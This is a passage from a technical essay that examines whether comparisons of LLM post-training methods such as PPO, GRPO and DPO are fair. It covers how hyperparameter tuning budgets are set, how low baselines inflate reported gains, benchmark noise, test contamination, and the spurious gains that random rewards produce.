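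Li fixed the bug, published it as a warning and retrained the main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters. DPO then scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2% in three runs, and SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The order of the methods stayed the same. The reported standard deviations divide by the number of runs instead of one fewer, which makes them too small with so few seeds. DPO's reported value is 0.61 points, while the usual estimate is 0.75.

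It is unclear whether the comparison of 20 losses has the same fault. According to the paper, 12 of them ended with byte-identical losses across all five seeds because of the sampler. If the training was identical, the models should be too. They were tested with greedy decoding, which involves no deliberate randomness, so the standard deviation of their scores should be zero or very close to it. Yet the smallest standard deviation in the table is 0.60 points, and DPO's is 2.27. The statement about identical losses and the table of scores may come from different sets of runs. Until someone reconciles them, the p-values are hard to interpret, because their meaning depends on what varied between the five runs.

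### How large a win could the test detect?

Suppose the standard deviations are right. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point or more, equal to 0.8 standard deviations. The two figures don't agree, since 1 point is only 0.44 of DPO's standard deviation. More importantly, the 80% is wrong. For two groups of five, a standard calculation gives these chances of a significant result:

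| True difference (standard deviations) | At the 5% level | With the Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 2% |
| 2.0 | about 80% | about 25% |
| 3.4 | over 99% | 80% |

If a variant's scores varied as much as DPO's, it would need a true lead of about 7.7 points over DPO to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. "No significant winner" therefore means that no variant is likely to have beaten DPO by much more than that, on this task and at these settings. It doesn't show that the variants are equal to DPO. Before any correction, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, and a gain in the middle of that range would be a good result in many papers. The estimate that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point also fits the results badly, since the averages run from 45.8% to 53.9% even without SimPO and AlphaPO.

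Li defends the default settings because they reflect how practitioners use these methods, and because tuning 20 variants separately would have multiplied the number of runs. Testing methods as practitioners use them is a reasonable purpose for a study, and identical settings are one idea of fairness. But Li also writes that the variants used their published defaults, although SimPO's β did not match its inventors' recommendation. Li accepts that tuning could close some of the gaps but thinks it unlikely to change the conclusion, partly because even the top variant's lead over DPO, at 2.5 standard deviations, wasn't significant. A lead that large is a reason to run more seeds, since a test this weak would often miss a real difference.

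Plain DPO is still a sensible default, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the alternatives and found little to gain by switching. However, their DPO needed a different β for almost every model and task.

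## Does an equal tuning budget make a comparison fair?

Equal tuning, the obvious remedy for unequal tuning, can mean at least four things: giving every method identical settings, the same number of tries, or the same compute, or having people who know and favour each method choose its settings. In the invented example that follows, a run of method B uses four times as much compute as a run of method A.

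| Method | Try 1 (shared settings) | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Best of tries 5–8 | Advocates' settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 GPU-hour per run) | 50 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
| B (4 GPU-hours per run) | 46 | 53 | 49 | 54 | Not run | 59 |

With the shared settings, A wins 50 to 46. With four tries each, B wins 54 to 52. With 8 GPU-hours each, A gets all eight tries and B gets only two, so A wins 55 to 53. With settings chosen by each method's advocates, B wins 59 to 56.

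Each of the four comparisons is equal in a different sense, and each answers a different question. Identical settings show what happens if someone swaps one method for another and changes nothing else. They are a poor test of the algorithms when a setting means something different in each, as β did in OXRL. Giving each method the same number of tries counts a PPO run that takes days as the same effort as a DPO run that takes hours. Equal compute suits a team with a fixed budget. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates), recommends it for methods with different numbers of hyperparameters. Having advocates tune their own methods probably comes closest to showing the best each method can do, but an old baseline may have no advocates left.

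Even when methods get the same number of tries, someone has to choose which values to search. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tested how much this choice matters with one optimizer, AdamW. They drew settings from a broad range and from a narrower range within it, both of which looked reasonable beforehand. With 20 tries from each, the narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks. On one image-recognition task, the typical error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. If the two ranges had been presented as two different methods, one would have beaten the other on every task despite the equal budget.

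Both methods also have to be tuned for the same goal. When Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW, a run with 20% fewer steps ended with an error of 22.7%, against 22.6% for the longer run. Someone who tuned a new method for speed could easily claim a 20% speedup over a baseline tuned for the lowest possible error.

### Seventeen algorithms with the same grid size

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), mainly from Google Research, is the largest attempt to compare RLHF algorithms on an equal tuning budget. It covered 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. The project started from Ahmadian and colleagues' case against PPO, which a 2024 workshop paper, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, had already extended to 16 algorithms.

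The researchers trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. For nearly every algorithm, they tried three values of each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations. Every search included the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty, while the third hyperparameter depended on the algorithm. They chose these settings after long conversations with the methods' developers, so the study combines an equal number of tries with some of the developers' knowledge.

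The top performers listed are IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. PPO is not among them. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a reward baseline | 69% | 69% |
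| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The comparison shows little sign of favouritism. Spangher had co-written the paper on DRO, one of the other methods tested, and DRO ranked in the middle. But the table only partly supports the list of winners, since IPO and best-of-N cloning both scored below PPO on dialogue.

PPO and GRPO each got a 27-point grid. PPO's third hyperparameter was the sampling temperature, with values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Its grid left out the batch size and λ, even though changing these settings had taken PPO from losing to winning in earlier studies. GRPO's third hyperparameter was the number of responses per prompt, one of its most useful settings because it directly affects how noisy the advantages are. I expect the choice of hyperparameters to matter more than a few extra tries for either method.

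The learning rates are a problem for every method. Of the 48 best rates listed in the appendix, 33 are 0.0000001, the lowest value in the grid. If the rate made no difference, only about a third of the best rates would be the lowest value. These runs don't show which methods would gain most from an even lower rate. Another nine of the best rates are 0.0000005, which isn't in the paper's described grid.

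*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, shows how to check whether tuning ranges are too narrow. The team trained policies for robots and games from fixed datasets, then compared how often the best 10% of runs and all runs had a setting close to the edge of its range. The median difference across algorithms was 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

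Spangher and colleagues used online DPO, so its good results in their study are weak evidence about offline DPO. In both summarization set-ups, their DPO performed best with its own hyperparameter, a "regularization weight", set to 0. This weight must do something different from the usual β, because setting β to 0 in the standard DPO loss would make the loss constant and the model would learn nothing.

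The win rates are rough. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points. The researchers also estimate that the judge was right about 70% of the time. If it erred equally often in both directions, a model that truly won every comparison would score only 70%, and a true lead of 10 points would show up as only 4. GRPO's 75% is above that maximum, which could be luck or a sign that the judge's mistakes favoured GRPO. PPO's 17-point deficit to GRPO on summaries is too large to be sampling noise, but its deficit of 9 or 10 points to the leaders on dialogue is borderline.

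According to the paper, each algorithm got a fixed compute budget, and the total was more than 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's own processors. The paper omits the hardware details for privacy reasons. A GRPO run with 50 responses per prompt generates far more text than a run with one, so without those details outsiders can't check whether the compute was equal.

Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their search was small compared with the number of possible settings, and that work focused on a single algorithm might get better results from it. I think their result is good evidence that PPO does worse than GRPO on short summaries when both are tuned with a modest, standard grid, but weak evidence about how well PPO can perform at its best.

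### Similar numbers of runs, different kinds of search

We can examine every run, not just the best ones, in the sweeps behind *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and recorded the largest gain in reward over the starting model within a fixed range of KL.

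| Task | Method | Runs | Median gain | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | GRPO | 13 | 2.066 | 2.117 |
| Safety | PPO | 13 | 1.698 | 2.084 |
| Safety | DPO | 18 | 1.361 | 1.690 |
| Summaries | GRPO | 15 | 0.253 | 0.282 |
| Summaries | PPO | 15 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Summaries | DPO | 18 | 0.194 | 0.218 |

On safety, GRPO's best run beat PPO's by 0.033. Two other GRPO runs with identical listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909, a difference about six times as large. Chance or some unlisted setting therefore affected the result much more than the choice between the two algorithms' best runs did.

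GRPO and PPO got the same number of runs, but the searches differed. All the GRPO safety runs used a batch size of 256, while all the PPO safety runs used 32. The PPO sweep varied the KL penalty, learning rate, temperature and passes per batch, but not λ.

DPO had the most runs but may still have been the worst tuned. Its grid had 18 combinations, from three values of β, three learning rates and two batch sizes. The best run on safety used the lowest β and learning rate, while the best run on summaries used the highest of both. The optimum for each task could therefore lie outside the grid, in opposite directions. A few runs beyond those corners would probably have been more useful than repeating the same grid for both tasks.

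PPO does better on another measure in the same paper, the area under each method's curve of reward gain against KL. PPO had the larger area with all five seeds on both tasks. However, a model that drifts further from its starting point covers more KL and adds area, so this measure may favor PPO for moving further. The summarization areas are also hard to reconcile with the sweep. PPO's typical area of 2.3 over a KL range of 8 would need an average gain of about 0.29, more than any PPO run in the sweep achieved, so the areas may cover a wider range of KL.

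### Making the tuning procedure part of the entry

Dahl and colleagues argue that researchers can't compare algorithms like AdamW or, by extension, PPO, because these are templates that nobody can run without choosing settings or a procedure for finding them. The same template can give very different results with a different procedure, so Dahl and colleagues count the procedure, including the range of values to search, as part of the algorithm.

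Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, turns this idea into a competition. It measures how quickly an entry can train several standard models to a fixed level of accuracy on fixed hardware. Entrants can't change the models. They can compete in either of two ways:

- Under external tuning, the entrant submits a range of hyperparameter values, the same for every task. The benchmark draws settings from that range, runs them and uses the best. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, explains that each search is run five times and that the median of the five best times counts.
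- Under self-tuning, the entry gets no outside search. It must use one configuration for every task or adjust itself during training, and any time it spends on trying settings counts against it.

Letting each method's advocates submit its tuning range, under an equal tuning budget, prevents a baseline from losing because a rival's inventor chose a bad range for it. Someone who wants the baseline to win can submit a better one. This arrangement also favors methods that are easy to tune.

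An RLHF benchmark with the same rules would treat Xu and colleagues' PPO and a library's default PPO as separate entries, each with its own ranges for λ and batch size. This would describe more accurately what the existing studies compared, but repeated searches on several tasks would take hundreds of RLHF runs.

Even a fair contest doesn't show which part of an entry made it do well. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest self-tuning results. Second place out of 13 went to an entry based on AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry phased in that average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average had little effect and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that really used the slow average came twelfth. A reader who saw only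 the names on the leaderboard would wrongly credit AdEMAMix for a result that came from tuning AdamW.

### Comparing curves instead of single scores

Most of the comparisons above score each method at one point, usually the end of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compare whole curves instead. They test a model at regular intervals during training and fit an S-shaped curve to its pass rate $R$ as a function of the compute $C$ spent so far:

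$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods both start at 0.20 and have $B = 1$. The faster one has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours. The slower one has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its halfway point at 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster method leads 0.35 to 0.30. The curves cross at 5,000, and by 10,000 the slower method leads 0.51 to 0.47. Two papers that each give both methods equal compute could therefore report opposite winners, depending on when each paper stopped training.

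Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on these experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They usually fitted the curve to the first half of a run and checked it against the second half. For their combined recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so the researchers treat ceilings less than 0.02 apart as tied.

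Fitting curves avoids the arbitrary stopping point but doesn't correct for bad settings, because each curve reflects the whole recipe. In an early version, computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without any change to the algorithm. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the recipe. CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO in the early experiments, but DAPO's loss reached about the same ceiling as CISPO in the finished ScaleRL recipe. The researchers also used one learning rate throughout, so a method that needed a different one would have got a worse curve.

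According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance usually plateaus only far beyond most training budgets. Before that, a curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling fits about as well as one that levels off. Predictions from either type of curve were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. The choice of curve matters a great deal further out. A power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first half of their longest run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

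### Is it unfair to reward a method for being easy to tune?

Many people who train models would say that each method's best score is the wrong thing to compare. They have a week and a few GPUs, so a method that works on the second try is better for them than one that might win after 50. On this view, PPO's poor results in a small grid search are useful information about PPO. Research on optimizers offers some support. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) argues that the popular optimizer Adam is valuable largely because good settings for it are easy to find, and *DeepOBS* also treats ease of tuning as a relevant property of a method.

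I think ease of tuning is a real merit, but a single score can't show it. If PPO loses to GRPO after 13 tuning runs each, PPO's best possible score may be lower, or it may be harder to reach. A team that can do more runs needs to know which, so it makes sense to measure the two separately. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) partly did this by comparing optimizers at four tuning budgets, the largest with 75 runs.

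Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on nine tasks. On each task, a score of 1 means training reached its target just as the time budget ran out, and a score of 2 means it took half that time. A configuration that would have needed more than twice the budget scores zero.

| Optimizer | Typical configuration (median) | Configurations that mostly failed | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
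|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0.43 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 0.00 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.06 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.00 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo is the best choice for someone who can make up to about five tuning attempts. NAdamW is best for someone who has to find one configuration and use it for every task, and Muon is best for someone who can tune each task separately. These results with real optimizers show the same pattern as the invented example. A table like this for PPO, GRPO and DPO would be more informative than another comparison of their best runs.

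Khatri and colleagues also explicitly distinguish ease of tuning from the best achievable performance. They prefer CISPO to DAPO partly because CISPO is much less sensitive to its clipping setting, but they say that a carefully tuned DAPO could reach a similar ceiling. Readers can then decide how much easier tuning matters to them.

Ease of tuning is hard to measure fairly because it also depends on the range of hyperparameter values tried. GRPO looked much easier to tune than PPO in the safety sweep described earlier, because its median score was close to its best while PPO's was far below its own best. But the GRPO runs used only learning rates between 2e-7 and 5e-7, and a narrow range around good values would make almost any method look easy to tune. The range should be based on what a newcomer would know before starting, and researchers may disagree about what that is.

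Ranking methods may also take more tuning tries than finding good settings for each one. In Omi and colleagues' robot-control experiments, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tries for each method, but the order of the methods took longer to settle. The RLHF sweeps here used between 13 and 27 configurations per method, so they may have found decent settings for many of the algorithms without showing which algorithm is best.

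## Can the evaluation understate the baseline?

The way researchers measure a baseline can also understate it, even if its code and settings are perfect. Many RLVR papers start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and test it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the model at 49.4% before further training. When they made it begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%, although it could not run the code it wrote. A training method that only taught the model to open its answers this way would appear to add 15 points.

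### Where the points go missing

An evaluation can understate the baseline if its prompt doesn't suit the model. Chat models are trained on questions wrapped in a template, a fixed set of markers and instructions. A base model, which has had only pretraining, has not learned to use one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen base models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that chat models lost accuracy without their template. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

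The scoring program can also miss correct answers. It usually looks for the final answer in a set place, such as a LaTeX box, and may mark a correct answer elsewhere as wrong. In OXRL, changing the rule for finding the answer moved SimPO from first to fourth place. Low limits on response length cause a similar problem by cutting off solutions before the answer.

Reinforcement learning is good at fixing these problems because its reward often comes from the same kind of answer check as the test score, so the model is rewarded for boxing its answers and staying within the length limit. SFT and DPO learn from existing responses, which may follow a different format. Mismeasurement can therefore distort comparisons between two trained models as well as comparisons of one model before and after training.

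Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, measured how much of their result came from format. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. In a control with 1,209 problems, they rewarded any response from which the scoring program could extract an answer, right or wrong. That alone raised the score to 65.0%, which is 77% of the gain from rewarding correct answers on the same problems.

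Wang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, check whether the small untrained model's responses contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not. QwQ-32B found the right answer in 35.8% of them, almost the same as the scoring program's 36.0%, so a strict answer parser doesn't explain the low score. But about 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, which may have kept it from finishing. The score was probably an accurate count of right answers from a model that was working badly under that prompt.

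Two smaller details also favoured the trained model. The training software saved models at a higher numerical precision than the downloaded original. Saving the untrained model the same way raised its score from 36.0% to 39.6%, but Wang and colleagues kept the lower figure as their baseline. They also saved a checkpoint every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps and, by default, reported the one with the best average on the six test benchmarks, while the untrained model had no checkpoints to choose from. Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the trained model's score somewhat by chance, though much less than choosing the best of 100 independent tries would, because the checkpoints came from a single run and resemble each other.

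### Low baselines in popular papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including the two just described. They compared the papers' baseline scores, measured before training, with those in Qwen's own releases and in Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardized tests. The papers' scores were often much lower, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below what the untrained model scored when measured correctly.

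The table applies the same check to MATH-500 results from those two papers and from *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that wasn't among the seven. The standardized baselines come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Study and training | Starting model | Reported baseline | Standardized baseline | After training | Reported gain | Gain over standardized baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
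| Shao and colleagues, correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Shao and colleagues, random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Shao and colleagues, format reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, one example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, one example | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
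| Wu, Wang and colleagues, correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 6.4 |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues, random rewards | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 16.7 | −7.1 |

Training on correct answers still helps in every case, but by much less than the papers reported. Random rewards, assigned by coin flip, appeared to add 16.7 points to Qwen2.5-7B, but the trained model scored 7.1 points below the standardized baseline.

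The format-reward model's deficit of 1.1 points is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of a score on 500 questions is about two points. The deficit also depends on when training stops. The model scored 63.2% at step 300, but at step 150 the same kind of training had reached 71.4%, well above the standardized baseline, while random rewards had reached only 65.0%.

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' second-hand summary of the critique, describes another case, a method that rewarded a model for its own confidence. The baseline score on grade-school problems was low because the untrained model didn't follow the required answer format. With the usual boxed format, the untrained model outscored the trained one.

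The table's last column also has a weakness, because it subtracts a score measured in one set-up from a score measured in another. Better prompts and settings might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the column understates the gain. The true gain probably lies between the last two columns. Measuring it would require running both models through the same good evaluation, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs. They concede that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model that sees no examples with an untrained one that sees several in its prompt. But they argue that a method that improves reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training.

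Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured both models themselves. They repeated the Spurious Rewards experiment and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gains largely brought it up to the score the untrained model already got without a chat template. This supports the critics' account for that model.

### How the criticised researchers responded

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to *Spurious Rewards*, reported that the original results held across several prompts and acknowledged that papers with different prompts can report different baselines. It also found a prompt that worked better than any of the established ones it tried. This prompt, which was meaningless LaTeX placeholder text, raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, compared with the 21.4 points gained from training with random rewards.

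This supports the critics but also complicates their correction. If placeholder text raises the model's score to about 69%, then 64.3% isn't its best untrained score either. A model this sensitive to its prompt may have no single "true" baseline, only the best score that a reasonable search has found so far.

Shao and colleagues revised their abstract in February 2026 to say that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the first version, they had already warned against testing methods only on Qwen, so the revision sharpens their original point more than it retracts it.

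Wang and colleagues also address format in their appendix, and conclude that fixing it explains much of their improvement but not all. Their results support this conclusion. They put their training problem and a model-written solution into the prompt as an example, without any training. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on that problem. The example accounts for 24.4 of the 28.2 points gained. For the smaller model, it accounts for 23.0 of 36.8 points.

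Four official examples from Qwen worked less well, bringing the larger model only to 59.2%. A researcher who tried only those would have credited training with a gain of 20 points instead of about four.

Shao and colleagues' measurements suggest why the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scores so low before training in some papers. In their tests it wrote Python in 92% of its responses and got 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its responses in ordinary language. Switching from code to language accounted for 94% of its average gain from training. The problems it answered in ordinary language may have been easier, but 61.5% is close to the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. A prompt that discouraged code might have produced most of the improvement.

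### Small tests and unstable scores

Even a careful evaluation can rank the wrong model higher by chance. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for reasoning models, has 30 questions a year, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score. One more right answer adds 2.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions, and 0.2 points on MATH-500.

Models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so their scores vary between runs. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each AIME question, its score would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Real models vary less because they nearly always solve some questions and never solve others. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. With that standard deviation, two equally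 good models tested once each would differ by two or more questions (at least 6.7 points) nearly half the time.

They also varied other parts of the evaluation while leaving the models unchanged.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed, over 20 runs of each of nine models | Standard deviations of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens from sampling | Up to 8 points |
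| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points for one model on AIME 2024 and 6 for another |
| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |

The hardware effect is surprising because it appeared even after averaging over several seeds. The 4.5-point software difference is less certain because each score averages only three seeds, and Hochlehnert and colleagues say such differences are generally one or two points.

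Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable scores. A researcher who picks the best temperature for the new method but tests the baseline at a default value has tuned the new method more, even though this tuning involves no training. If the researcher picks that temperature using the test questions, the new method's score also benefits from luck, because it is the best of several tries.

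Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models with the same software and hardware, using suitable settings for each and ten seeds on the smallest tests. Many of the reported gains disappeared. OpenRS had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points over DeepSeek's distilled model. In the retest, its three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model. The best version's 2.6-point lead is smaller than its standard error of 2.9. STILL-3 and Light-R1 showed no significant gain either.

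DeepScaleR kept its gains, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the starting model. Its lead on the 2024 exam is about three standard errors. Two other methods, II-Thought and FastCuRL, improved modestly on the 2024 exam but not significantly on the 2025 exam.

Methods that started from base models did better. SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% on MATH-500 to between 76.5% and 79.4%, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the plain PPO project with λ = 1, raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat the instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, but in their table it scored lower on one of the six, Minerva (31.6% against 34.9%). These results make it hard to dismiss the gains from reinforcement learning as measurement error, but they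 do mean that a gain of a few points on AIME from one run is almost no evidence that one algorithm is better than another.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes two further ways an evaluation can favour the trained model. It can give that model a larger evaluation budget than the baseline, or it can count lucky guesses as correct when the model has learned to guess instead of abstaining.

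### Benchmarks that the model has seen

Some measurement problems depend on the combination of model and test. One is contamination, where test questions were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

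A contaminated test can hide the difference between a strong method and a weak one. If a model has memorized the answers, training only has to make it produce them, and almost any training signal might do that. In Shao and colleagues' results on MATH-500, random rewards produced 74% of the gain from rewards based on correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards based on correct answers did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

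Random rewards can change a model's behavior even though they push each response up as often as down. One explanation is the clipping that GRPO shares with PPO. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.85 when it was sampled, and the clip range is 0.2. While its current probability is between 0.68 and 1.02, the random pushes cancel out on average. Below 0.68, clipping removes the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones. Above 1.02 it would do the opposite, but no probability can exceed 1. The net effect on tokens that are already likely can therefore only be upward, so training reinforces what the model already tends to do.

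Clipping matters for comparisons between algorithms because not every method uses it. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO drifted toward whichever choice the starting model made more often, while REINFORCE did not. If the starting model's more common behavior happens to help on the benchmark, GRPO could beat REINFORCE without learning more from the rewards.

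To test their explanation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the success of random rewards on MATH-500.

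The experiment does not establish that conclusion. Long sums with decimals differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new. The correct reward was also different, because it gave partial credit for close answers. More importantly, the model assigned much lower probabilities to its answers on the new problems, typically about 0.5 per token in the 10-step version. By the clipping argument, random rewards should do little for a model with such low probabilities, whether or not it has seen the test.

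### Tasks that the model can already do

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues argue instead that weak training signals work when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k, even if the test is uncontaminated. On a set of logic problems called Operation, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could complete any truncated problem word for word, so there was no sign of contamination. Both models were already fairly capable on these problems, and random rewards raised Qwen from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama from 60.4% to 69.2%.

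The Qwen result needs some caution. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured this model at 40.8% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.6% for single answers. Even a majority vote over 16 answers in the first evaluation scored only 54.2%. That evaluation may also have understated Qwen's baseline on Operation. Llama had already been instruction-tuned and is less likely to have had this problem, so its smaller gain is the better evidence. On a second clean task that supposedly suited both models, rewarding wrong answers lowered both scores.

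The following results for Qwen2.5-7B show how a suitable task affects a comparison of methods. SynLogic is a set of puzzles that the model could hardly solve before training. The first three methods use the same algorithm, DAPO, but the second and third ignore some of the responses.

| Training | MATH-500 | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% |
| Learning from right and wrong responses | 71.0% | 42.6% |
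| Learning only from right responses | 70.3% | 24.8% |
| Learning only from wrong responses | 68.7% | 1.5% |
| One selected training problem | 65.2% | 0.8% |

The first three methods are within 2.3 points of each other on MATH-500, so someone who tested them only on that benchmark might have called them equivalent. On SynLogic, one works well, one works moderately well and one doesn't work at all. The low baseline on MATH-500 can't explain this, because it is the same for every method.

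Ties between algorithms on Qwen models and familiar mathematics are weak evidence that the algorithms are equally good. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO and PPO tied at large batch sizes. Part of their evidence came from such an experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, but their terminal tasks showed a similar pattern.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a test on which random rewards do well can't separate good methods from bad ones.

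### Judges and length in preference training

In preference training, a judge model replaces the answer check. If the judge rates long answers higher, a method that makes responses longer will score higher even if they are no better, much as a method that teaches a model to box its answers scores higher with a strict parser. In the July 2024 experiments, for example, SimPO led DPO only after a correction for length. The choice of judge can also change the ranking. In Lanchantin and colleagues' 2025 experiments, GRPO led online DPO by about four points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but trailed it with GPT-4.

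These errors are harder to correct than the ones in mathematics, where researchers can use reference answers to check whether a scoring program has missed a correct response. There is no reference answer for how long a good reply should be, so a length correction is itself a judgment about what people want. It can favour one method as easily as the bias it removes can. Human ratings help researchers choose between judges, as they did when Rafailov and colleagues picked the prompt for GPT-4, but people may prefer longer answers too.

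## What do shared implementations fix, and what do they leave?

Several of the false results described so far arose because two methods ran on different software. The DeepSpeed bug that Limozin and colleagues found, for example, lowered only the SFT baseline's scores. If both methods run in one library, a bug like that will often affect both. But users still have to choose good settings themselves, and an error in the library can affect all of them.

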